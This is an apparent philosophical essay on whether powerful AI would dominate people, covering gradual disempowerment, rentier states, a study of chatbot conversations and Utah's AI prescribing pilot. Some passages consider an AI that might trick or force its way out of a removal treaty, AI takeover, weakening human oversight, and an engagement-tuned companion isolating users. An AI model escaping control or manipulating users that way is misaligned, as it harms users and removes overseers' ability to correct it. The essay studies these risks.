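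Kolodny, in *Replies*, calls worries about domination an "unstable amalgam" of different concerns. His own complaint is about inferiority, and Pettit reports that he thinks only human individuals can be anyone's superiors. On that view, people could not be inferior to a super-AI, though they might be inferior to its owners. This unexpectedly supports Calvin.

Pettit objects that Kolodny's complaint can disappear too easily. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted the power the law gave him, Nora would no longer rank below him in Kolodny's sense, though he could still overrule her. Anyone who thinks she would still have a complaint has reason to think people under a kind AI would too.

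### Whether the reply counts against a kind AI

Lovett and Pettit's reply mostly strengthens Sparrow's argument. The jogger is safe from her neighbours partly because they would have to find each other and agree on a plan. A superintelligence that ran the police, the power supply and the banks could act alone, and it would know what it could do. A republican can therefore consistently say that Lena is free among her neighbours but would be unfree under the AI.

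The reply also suggests how people could lose the power to resist. They can check a government only if they expect others to join them and have a way to organise. An AI that controlled phones and news could, without using force, keep them from learning how many others agreed with them.

The reply is less reassuring if many AI systems share the power. Suppose thousands of AI agents work for banks, landlords and public agencies, and none of them could ruin Lena alone. If they can't act together, they don't dominate her. But copies of one model might predict one another's answers well and agree on a plan in seconds, so the obstacles that protect the jogger would protect Lena much less.

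Simpson's own conclusion partly supports the other side. He argues that since nobody can escape the power of groups, a person's freedom has to be compatible with relying on other people's virtue. Someone could then ask why Lena can't be free while relying on an AI's virtue.

Part of the answer is that relying on several people is safer than relying on one ruler. Suppose each of Lena's three neighbours independently has a 1 in 100 chance of turning violent in a given year, and it would take two of them to overpower her. The chance that at least two turn violent in the same year is about 3 in 10,000. If one ruler with the same 1 in 100 chance could overpower her alone, she would be more than thirty times as likely to face an attack that could succeed. Three copies of the same AI that always turned violent together would be no safer than the one ruler.

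Carter and Kramer could make this point too, because it is about probability. Republicans can add that Lena and her neighbours depend equally on one another's decency, since she could join with one of them against another. A superintelligence would not have this reason to care whether Lena was decent.

### An AI that prevents a war

Imagine two hostile countries with 30 million people each. There is a 1 in 5 chance that they will go to war in the next 30 years, and a war would kill 2 million people. An AI system could reduce the chance to 1 in 100 if both countries gave it control of their armed forces, ports and communications. Neither country would trust the other to leave the system in place, so they would have to make it impossible to remove.

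A welfarist, who judges arrangements only by how well people's lives go, would first compare expected deaths. Without the AI, war causes 400,000 expected deaths. With it, war causes 20,000, so the AI saves 380,000 lives on average. But suppose the AI might also turn on people and kill 20 million of them. If the chance of this is 1 in 200, it adds 100,000 expected deaths, and the AI is still worth having. If the chance is 1 in 40, it adds 500,000, and having the AI is worse than going without it. Expected deaths are the same with or without the AI when the chance is about 1 in 53.

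The welfarist also has a reason to dislike an AI that nobody can remove. If the countries make peace in ten years, the danger of war may almost vanish, but they will still face the danger from the AI.

A defender of non-interference would probably accept the AI if it was very likely to behave well. War brings conscription, bombing and perhaps occupation, whereas this AI might interfere with only a few generals. Simpson describes Kramer's example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but spends his time looking for food and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates people without making them less free, and he could say the same of the AI. He and Carter would still want to know whether people would be punished for trying to dismantle it, because if so, they would have lost some freedom.

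A republican would say that 60 million people lost freedom on the day the AI took over, because from then on it could cut off their food or their phones at will. The countries could still have a republican reason to accept the AI, since Lovett and Pettit want institutions that give people as much non-domination as can be expected, and a war might leave the losing side under an occupying army. If the chance of war is 1 in 5 and half of the 60 million would live under occupation afterward, the expected number of people under occupation is 6 million, far fewer than the 60 million under the AI. However, an occupying army might have more power over each person's daily life than the AI would.

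The result also depends on what the AI controls. A system that could only block missile launches would have power over the generals but very little over Lena. The republican objection is much stronger if the system also runs the ports and communications.

Republicans can care about things besides freedom. According to a liberal critic in *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic*, Pettit gave non-domination strict priority over other political values, and Lovett has cautiously retreated from this. Gheaus treats non-domination as one good among others. Sparrow accepts that people might sometimes be right to become an AI's pets, though he thinks they should see the prospect as a threat, not a promise. A republican and a welfarist could therefore both vote for the AI, but the republican would still regard the loss of freedom as bad and would want to end the AI's unchecked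 power as soon as this was safe.

The countries might not have to accept a permanent ruler. They want to make the AI impossible to remove because each fears that the other will suddenly withdraw. A treaty could deal with that fear by letting the two legislatures remove the AI together after a year's notice, much like Andrea's arrangement with Bob about the key to her alcohol cupboard. The AI could then frustrate either country's wishes for a while without being a master over both. This would work only if the AI couldn't trick or force its way out during that year, which becomes harder to ensure as the AI becomes more capable relative to its overseers.

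## How people could lose influence without any takeover

People could lose influence over their societies gradually, without a clear handover date like the day two countries put an AI system in charge of their armed forces. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary improvements in AI could bring this about, as companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another, each for a sensible reason. This would not require any AI system to want power or anyone to seize it.

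### Why institutions have mostly served people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, though not automatically. People influence these systems on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. A king who wants an army needs healthy young men, and a shoe manufacturer needs people who can make shoes and people who can afford them.

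People gain a lot from being needed, which is easy to overlook because no large society has ever managed without them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed people to produce things and to fight.

Slavery is a problem for this view because slaveholders needed their slaves and still treated them appallingly. Being needed seems to protect people only when they can withhold what others need, by striking, emigrating or refusing to fight.

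If AI systems can do the same work for less, workers achieve little by withholding their labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect people's votes and purchases to matter less as well. They add that economies and states already reward some behaviour that harms people, and that AI may be better at earning those rewards. A human salesman might be too ashamed to sell a confused old man his fourth insurance policy, but shame wouldn't stop a system trained only to maximise sales.

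### The economy

Most people get money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. Suppose households do 60% of a country's spending. AI then takes over nearly all the jobs, and the economy grows tenfold. Households now live on dividends and benefits. They are twice as rich as before and spend twice as much, but that is only 12% of the country's spending. The other 88% goes mostly on machines, buildings and electricity that companies buy in order to grow, and AI systems increasingly decide what to buy.

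Nobody in this country is poorer, but households' share of spending has fallen from 60 per cent to 12, so builders and power companies have much less reason to care what households want. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need to live.

Duvenaud describes how relative disempowerment could become absolute. For a long time, people might enjoy cheap goods and luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. But after that economy had doubled enough times, basic resources such as land or power would become scarce again, and people would have to compete with the machines for them. A family living on an acre might then look selfish, because the same land and sunshine could run a vast number of digital minds.

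### The state

A government that taxes wages needs people to earn them. Suppose it raises 100 billion a year, including 70 billion from what workers earn and spend. If half of all workers go on strike, it loses roughly 3 billion a month. If AI companies later pay 90 billion of the 100, their machines keep running during a similar strike, and the government loses about 400 million a month.

States also need people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a bureaucracy staffed by humans can do only what they can think of and are willing to do. A clerk may lose a file on purpose, and a soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes his sister.

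Officials could remove the people who check AI decisions without meaning any harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once AI systems allocate resources quickly, human deliberation looks like an expensive bottleneck, and institutions "rationally optimize it away". For example, a benefits office might use AI to decide 60,000 claims a year and have staff spend 20 minutes checking each one. The checks take 20,000 hours, or about twelve full-time salaries. If the staff change one decision in a hundred, a minister can reasonably say that twelve salaries is a lot to pay for 600 corrections. But once the checkers have gone, nobody in the office can refuse to apply an unlawful rule.

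Elections could continue while people lost influence. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely more and more on AI advice until they mainly pass it on, and he thinks this might serve voters better at first. He also expects candidates to promise human oversight and then fail to deliver it, because countries that kept slower human decision-makers would fall behind their rivals. Governments can tolerate protesters who block roads partly because most people have jobs to go to. He thinks governments would restrict protest to survive if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing else to do.

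### Culture

Ideas have so far depended on people to repeat them and live by them, which limits the spread of ideas that harm their followers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, have almost died out because they could grow only by converting or adopting outsiders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken this limit. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and were most of what they talked to, a way of thinking could spread widely even if it ruined the people who adopted it.

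AI could change what people believe without anyone intending it to. A company that sells an AI companion might test two versions every week and keep the one that people talk to for longer. If one version happens to suggest to lonely users that their friends don't really understand them, and those users then see their friends less and talk to the companion more, the company will keep that version. After a hundred such tests, the companion may have changed what millions of people think about friendship.

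*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed online critique of the paper, accepts that AI could remove an old limit on culture but replies that people will still choose what to consume, guided by strong instincts against dying and a tendency to copy others who are visibly doing well. In the comments, Kulveit answers that culture largely determines what people want. He cites anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but influence right-wing debate in the United States. The example shows that influence doesn't always follow wealth, but it doesn't rule out people recovering from bad influences, as they sometimes do.

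### Whether the losses reinforce one another

Losing influence in one system may not matter much if people can make up for it in another. For example, voters who had lost their wages could tax AI companies. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce one another. AI companies with more money could buy more political influence and fund more of the culture. A culture full of friendly AI characters could make people more willing to hand over decisions. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would be reluctant to upset them.

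*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the good point that feedback can also work in the other direction. Economies, states and cultures start out serving people fairly well, so each may help keep the others that way. Another of the paper's authors replies that things could still easily go wrong, and worries most that people will come to believe they should hand power to AI as quickly as possible.

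Competition is a better explanation, because it pushes mostly toward replacing people. If AI managers are faster and cheaper, a company that keeps human managers loses customers, whatever its owners prefer. The strength of this pressure depends on how much companies and countries gain by removing people, and on whether they can agree not to. Nobody has measured either for an economy run by AI.

### Why this answers Calvin

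Susan Calvin told Byerley that mankind never had any say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, she overlooked that those forces consisted of people's actions. Hail falls whatever people do, but a market stops if nobody works or buys, and an army can't fight if its soldiers go home. This gave even people who had no vote and understood nothing about economics some influence over their rulers.

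Calvin could reply that this hold wasn't control. Most people couldn't set goals for their society and reliably achieve them, and the influence they had was weak, unequal and often unconscious. But influence can protect people even when it falls well short of control. A miner may not be able to set his wage, but if his manager knows he can leave for another mine, the manager has a reason to treat him better. Premise 1 of the replacement argument is therefore much less true of markets and states than of the climate. People and these institutions depended on each other, whereas AI would leave people dependent on institutions that no longer depended on them.

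### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument about the state by comparing it with rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or another resource. The idea is that a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes doesn't need to please them. The comparison is natural, but they assert it without testing it.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) repeat the comparison in a stronger form in *Position*, a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states where most citizens live in "abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich, give their citizens free schooling and health care, and employ many of them in government. Venezuela is very poor today, but it lived on oil through four decades of elected governments before its economy collapsed in the 2010s.

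The evidence that oil harms democracy is better, though political scientists dispute it. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that becoming more reliant on oil didn't make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the damage appears mainly after the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries that foreign companies had run. If they are right, the harm depends on whether the money reaches the government without passing through its citizens' hands, which would fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument well.

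Norway is the usual counterexample. It was an established democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. It also kept taxing its workers, so the state continued to depend on them.

Oil states are an imperfect guide to AI. Oil revenue can pay for a police force, but people still have to do the policing, so even the richest oil state needs people to work for it. AI might both generate the money for a police force and do its work, in which case the record of oil states would understate the danger. Workers can also be needed and still have little influence. In the Gulf states, migrants do much of the work but have few political rights, because employers who can send workers home don't have to listen to them.

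The comparison therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that governments may share less power with people whose taxes they don't need, but it gives little reason to think they will let those people starve. Republican theorists would still object to this smaller share of power, since a Saudi citizen with a comfortable government salary has no vote that could remove the people who pay it.

### Did firms and bureaucracies get there first?

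Companies and bureaucracies were taking decisions away from ordinary people long before AI. A miner in Butte in 1900 had little say in what the Anaconda company did, and someone applying for a passport has little say in how the passport office works. If people have been losing influence for a century or more, AI may only continue the trend.

One reply is that these organisations had to keep enough people healthy and willing to run them. Employees could leak documents, work slowly or resign, which gave them some bargaining power even when their employers treated them badly. AI differs from earlier steps in the same direction because it would remove the last people from the process.

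That reply works, but the objection still weakens the argument somewhat. Governments and companies often served people badly even while depending on them, so dependence can't fully explain why people have done well. Laws, unions and decency must explain some of it, and as automation spreads, those might outlast the need for workers.

### Is capitalism the real cause?

In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that people often blame AI for the effects of economic incentives. In their example, the same AI assistant could give each doctor in a practice more time to listen to patients, or let managers give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. They quote the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism".

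They point to Apertus as evidence that people can develop AI under other incentives. Swiss public institutions built this language model on public computers, with licensed data and hydropower. They want governments to tax and redistribute AI profits, enforce antitrust law, and make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, but they don't want to slow AI down.

Kulveit and colleagues could accept most of this, since their argument is also about incentives. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* combines the two views. He thinks AI could corrode liberal democracy just by amplifying existing trends, such as the concentration of capital. This could happen without AI malfunctioning or anyone meaning harm, even while AI made people materially better off.

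However, ending capitalism wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a socialist government owned every machine in the country and the machines did all the work. Citizens could no longer strike, and the government wouldn't need their taxes. It would also still have rivals abroad. Schneier and Sanders are right that the managers of the medical practice have a choice, but under public ownership people would have only their votes to keep the government acting in their interests.

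### Owners, officials and kings

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that some people will keep power because they own things. If wages disappear and AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI advisers can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. This assumes that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

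On this view, a few people would probably end up with enormous power, rather than everyone losing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that if researchers solve alignment, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replies that someone can legally own something and have little real power over it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has practically no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses her savings while she can still work will probably manage, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments may starve if the state stops protecting her property. Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the state as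 an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship.

The example of the King is weaker than it looks, because the English monarchy's loss of power was closer to a violent takeover followed by some prudent concessions. A commenter points out that Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and that his son James II lost the throne when he defied Parliament again. Later kings gave up what power remained partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James, and to Louis XVI in France.

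Besides the monarchy, Duvenaud gives the example of English landowners, who had land and political connections when the Industrial Revolution began but mostly missed out on the new wealth, without any violence against them. But they stayed comfortable for a long time, and Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" about how human owners would end up with nothing. He still puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. However, he thinks the most likely future is one in which people lose some influence gradually, then lose the rest through a failure of alignment or a fast takeover.

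The objection about owners is a good reason to doubt that everyone will lose influence, but most people still could. If Lena owns no shares in AI companies, she loses her influence whether the new economy belongs to fifty people or to nobody. On a republican view, ownership by fifty people may even be worse for her freedom, because she would have identifiable masters.

### Would people just let it happen?

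In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and treat people as onlookers. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss worse but none that would slow the process. They expect AI-equipped security forces to deal with any revolution and otherwise hardly discuss conflict.

He thinks history makes a smooth decline unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters striking in 2023 demanded rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ in how they regulate technology and protect workers, so the European Union, China and the United States may respond to AI differently. AI companions could also divide people, since some users will become attached to them and others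 will resent being managed. He imagines "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on AI facing a movement of people who have lost theirs.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI. If enough people act on a prediction that they will lose influence, they may prevent that loss.

This is the best objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues describe what could happen if people don't respond effectively, and Jedlička gives several reasons to think they might. But his examples also illustrate the original worry. The machine-breakers achieved little, and he accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters had more bargaining power because studios still needed them to write scripts. A similar strike would achieve much less if AI could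 write the scripts just as well.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That is sensible if they keep the means to respond. But if they are losing their bargaining power, they may become less able to respond as they come to understand the problem. Jedlička acknowledges that events could follow the gradual pattern for a long time before a revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

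### Is it domination if nobody rules?

Suppose each of the twenty bakeries in Lena's town replaces its bakers with machines because the others are doing so. Her council automates its offices to save money, and Lena lets an AI assistant choose her bank and her news. Twenty years later, nobody in the town has much influence over anything, though every step was voluntary and nobody rules the town.

Agreeing to each step doesn't settle whether people are free. A man who freely sells himself into slavery is still unfree, because Pettit defines domination by the power someone is under now, not by how they came to be under it. Nobody in the town agreed to the overall result, either. Each baker might have preferred to keep his staff if the other nineteen had kept theirs, and Lena had no say in what any of them did.

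It is harder to say who dominates her. In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, the political philosopher Cordelli (2026) considers a similar problem about investors, who together determine which industries grow and which towns decline. But investors have no procedure for deciding jointly, they compete with one another, and any who ignored the pressure to cut costs would lose out to the rest. Cordelli concludes that no one rules through investment, and that the idea of impersonal domination makes no sense because it involves no dominating will and gives nobody a superior status. The same seems true of the twenty bakeries.

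Others think that domination doesn't need a ruler. *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) argues that institutions themselves can dominate people, so that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. Vrousalis argues that a pattern of domination can involve wrongs that can't be fully attributed to the people and groups in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for this view by describing domination as power that lets "agents or systems" control others.

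Calling Lena's situation domination takes it as seriously as it deserves, because she is exposed to decisions that can ruin her and that she can't check. But if a system that nobody directs can dominate her, we need to explain why hail can't. The obvious explanation is that people keep institutions going and could change them. Slavery fits this explanation because slaveholders and legislators could have abolished it. Lena's town fits it less well over time, because its people become less able to change anything as they lose influence.

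Cordelli's discussion of the state suggests a way to avoid some of this difficulty. She allows that a fully independent state may dominate its citizens if it could abandon a harmful economic system and doesn't. By the same reasoning, Lena's government dominates her as long as it could stop the automation and she cannot make it do so. Oddly, this domination would end if the government lost the ability to stop the automation, even though Lena would be no freer.

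Cordelli thinks the harm is alienation. She imagines people leaving the decisions that transform their lives to a computer that is trustworthy, transparent and responsive to reasons. It treats everyone alike, so nobody has an inferior status. But these people can't see their lives as something they have made, or as an expression of priorities they endorse and could revise. She says they would feel powerless and detached, and would have no reason to ingratiate themselves with anyone. This describes Lena well. Unlike Josef, who sells his horse cheaply to please the official, she has nobody in her town whom it would help her to please.

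In *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?* (2025), Cordelli argues that capitalism already causes people to lose collective control over the creation of the future. Cordelli wants citizens to take control of investment through public banks, planning and local assemblies, and voters could still choose to try this. After gradual disempowerment, they could not. Calvin could argue that if markets already alienate people, AI would only replace one form of alienation with another. But people would also lose the means of ending their alienation, even if they felt no more alienated than before.

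Domination and alienation can both describe the same town at different times. Particular managers and ministers dominate Lena as long as they decide how to use AI and she can't hold them to account. If the process goes so far that nobody can decide, alienation describes her situation better, unless the AI systems have become masters themselves. The two need different remedies. A court that can overrule the benefits agency would protect Lena from its managers, but it wouldn't give her a say in what sort of town she lives in.

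## How to judge whether influence is being lost

Suppose Lena's town automates and prospers. After twenty years, her income has doubled, and she has voted in every council election. The council can still legally reject the budget its AI system drafts, but it last did so nine years ago, and nobody on its staff could now write an alternative. Lena has lost influence, though one couldn't tell from her income or the town's constitution.

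Income is a poor measure of influence because people can live well on the generosity of someone they cannot influence. Elections are a better measure, but only if the winners can govern differently from how the losers would have. If representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend, as in the future that *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes, voters choose only who approves the recommendations.

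### Losing influence and losing the way back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic means of getting it back. People could be healthy and rich and still be disempowered in this sense. Meaningful influence here is a practical ability, exercised through institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

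The paper also separates how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. Suppose one country scores 0.3 for influence because it has handed its economy to AI during an emergency. Its officials regularly practise taking back control, so it has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss. A second country scores 0.8 because its ministers often overrule AI, but it has stopped training anyone to succeed them, so its chance is only 40 per cent. People in the second country have more influence today but are much more likely to lose it permanently. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet measure real ones. The paper offers its scale as shorthand and sets no threshold.

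The definition is about humanity as a whole and doesn't specify how influence is divided among people, so humanity might still count as having influence even if a few owners held all of it.

People also cannot directly observe whether a loss of influence is permanent. A society that has failed to regain influence for thirty years might still regain it later, so anyone who says the loss is permanent has to explain why recovery is impossible. Once that is true, it would be too late to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority, and suggests forecasting methods or long-running studies to catch such losses earlier. It makes sense to measure whether influence is becoming harder to regain while recovery is still possible.

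### What people let a chatbot decide

The largest study of AI and personal influence so far is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers studied what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what somebody truly valued, so they mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. A user might keep asking it whether she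 is a good person, or send her boyfriend a break-up message the chatbot wrote.

A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. When a rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message she had sent. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

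More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings came within one level of the human raters' ratings. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only when the right answer was "severe". The first step also screened out about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two harms was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Signs of actual harm to beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Rates varied a lot by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those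 about software.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave higher than average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, even when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. They gave lower ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Potential for harm became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, partly because the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

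These figures cover one company's chatbot, and the main sample covers only one week. The researchers looked at each conversation separately and did not follow users over time, so they could not count someone who regretted a message the next day but never told Claude. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, and they warn against treating any of the rates as precise.

### Being misled and being shut out

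Even perfect data of this kind would be weak evidence about gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues define situational disempowerment by how well people understand and act within their circumstances, whatever those are, so even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. They describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural, because it reduces people's ability to influence their institutions at all.

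Suppose Lena uses Claude to help her write to the council, which plans to close the library. Her facts are right, the letter expresses what she believes, and she sends it. By the study's criteria, this would not count as disempowerment. But if an AI system has already decided on the closure and no councillor can reverse it, her letter achieves nothing. Her neighbour has exchanged fifty messages with a chatbot and now believes that the mayor is spying on him. He is badly misled, but his vote still counts as much as before.

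A rate of 1 in 1,300 therefore doesn't show whether people still have influence over their institutions, and neither would a higher rate. The two problems may still be connected. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects values that their human members don't hold, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values while people were still doing it. The study doesn't test this, since it has no data on what such teams produce or how well they compete.

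### Five questions and the data to answer them

Republicans ask what power people are under and what hold they have on it. These questions apply that idea to any AI system that makes decisions about people:

| Question | Data that would help to answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Who can change what the system aims at? | Who has the legal power to do so, and what happened when they tried |
| How often do challenges succeed? | Challenges made and upheld, set against an independent estimate of how many decisions were wrong |
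| What does it cost to leave? | The price, quality and waiting time of the nearest alternative, and how many people have switched to it |
| What would it cost to go back? | How many people can still do the work, and how they manage when they practise without the system |
| Can those affected tell that they have lost? | Surveys of what people believe about their position, checked against the facts |

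The first question comes from Pettit's demand that people control the power they are under, and the third comes from Taylor's argument about competing employers. The fourth is a test of whether people have no realistic way back, which is the second condition of permanent disempowerment.

Researchers could easily misread the answer to the second question. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture that counts a decision as having meaningful human oversight only if somebody has the authority to override the algorithm and records show that overrides happen more often than a set minimum. This is much better than counting supervisors by job title, but an override rate is hard to interpret alone.

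The share of an AI system's decisions that staff overturn doesn't show how many of its mistakes they catch. If the staff of a benefits office rightly overturn 600 of 60,000 decisions, or 1 per cent, they have caught 80 per cent of the mistakes if the system made 750, but only 10 per cent if it made 6,000. Requiring staff to overturn a minimum share might also lead them to overturn good decisions to reach it. The office would learn more by slipping 200 deliberately wrong decisions in among the real ones, counting how many the staff caught, and correcting the rest before they affected anyone.

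Whether people can tell what they have lost is probably the hardest question to answer. Asking people factual questions would test this better than satisfaction surveys, since Claude's users gave good ratings to conversations that seem to have misled them. For example, researchers could ask Lena whether a caseworker would read her appeal against a benefits decision, then check whether one would. If most claimants wrongly believed that a person read their appeals, they would have lost some influence without noticing.

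All five answers also need a baseline. Susan Calvin's claim that mankind never had any say is about life before the Machines. To test a claim like hers, we have to compare an AI system with the arrangements it replaces, including their bad officials and long queues.

### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 a startup called Nolla Health began using AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne in Utah. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), an adult pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes she gets a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The system can prescribe only a few drugs applied to the skin, and it has to turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

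Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve every prescription at first. ABC News reports that this stage covers the first 100 patients. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent, along with every case involving a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a slightly different schedule, with one physician at the start and a weekly sample at the end. To move up a stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious harm to patients and written approval from the state. If something goes badly wrong, physicians go back to approving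 every prescription.

**Who can change its aims?** Patients can't change them directly. Nolla can propose safety benchmarks, but the state has to approve them, and it can end the pilot at any time for any reason. The pilot lasts a year, and the state can extend it up to twice, by a year each time. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so federal regulators may have a say too.

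A dispute over an earlier Utah pilot is better evidence of who has influence in practice. In that pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about it, and the state answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state declined to suspend the pilot. However, the state has met with the board to work through its concerns, removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, and made it harder for the company to move to lighter review. The board seems to have had some influence over the pilot's terms, but it couldn't stop the pilot.

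**How often do challenges succeed?** Nolla has to report complaints, cases passed to a human and its rate of agreement with physicians. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations. That figure doesn't measure patients' challenges, and it means little unless we also know how often two clinicians agree with each other. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed among themselves.

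The 95 per cent target also gives Nolla a reason to prefer reviewers who rarely object, since a reviewer who approved everything would produce perfect agreement. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. This makes the outside auditors who examine the system's decisions especially important.

Sampling can miss mistakes as well. Suppose the system eventually issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, and 10 are wrong in ways that patients don't notice. A 10 per cent sample has about a 35 per cent chance of containing none of those 10.

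**How hard is it to leave?** A patient can cancel her subscription, and she can consult a physician through the app at any time without paying extra. If she wants a doctor who doesn't work with Nolla, she has the same choices as before.

**How hard would it be to go back?** It would be easy now, because Utah's clinicians still treat acne and the old rule applies again as soon as the pilot ends. Fadul hopes that AI will free dermatologists from basic acne cases to spend more time on melanoma. That may be an excellent use of their time, but if they stopped seeing acne patients altogether, going back would mean finding or training people to do the work. The state could watch for this by recording how many clinicians treat acne and how long patients wait to see one.

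**Can patients tell what they have lost?** They know they are dealing with AI, because they have to give informed consent, and the state publishes its agreements with the companies. But they may not know which stage the pilot has reached. Every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's authority even when no physician has looked at it, so a patient could easily believe that one has.

### The care patients had before

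Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. Some people with acne presumably went without treatment, so it would be unfair to compare Nolla with a dermatologist who knows the patient well and can see her tomorrow.

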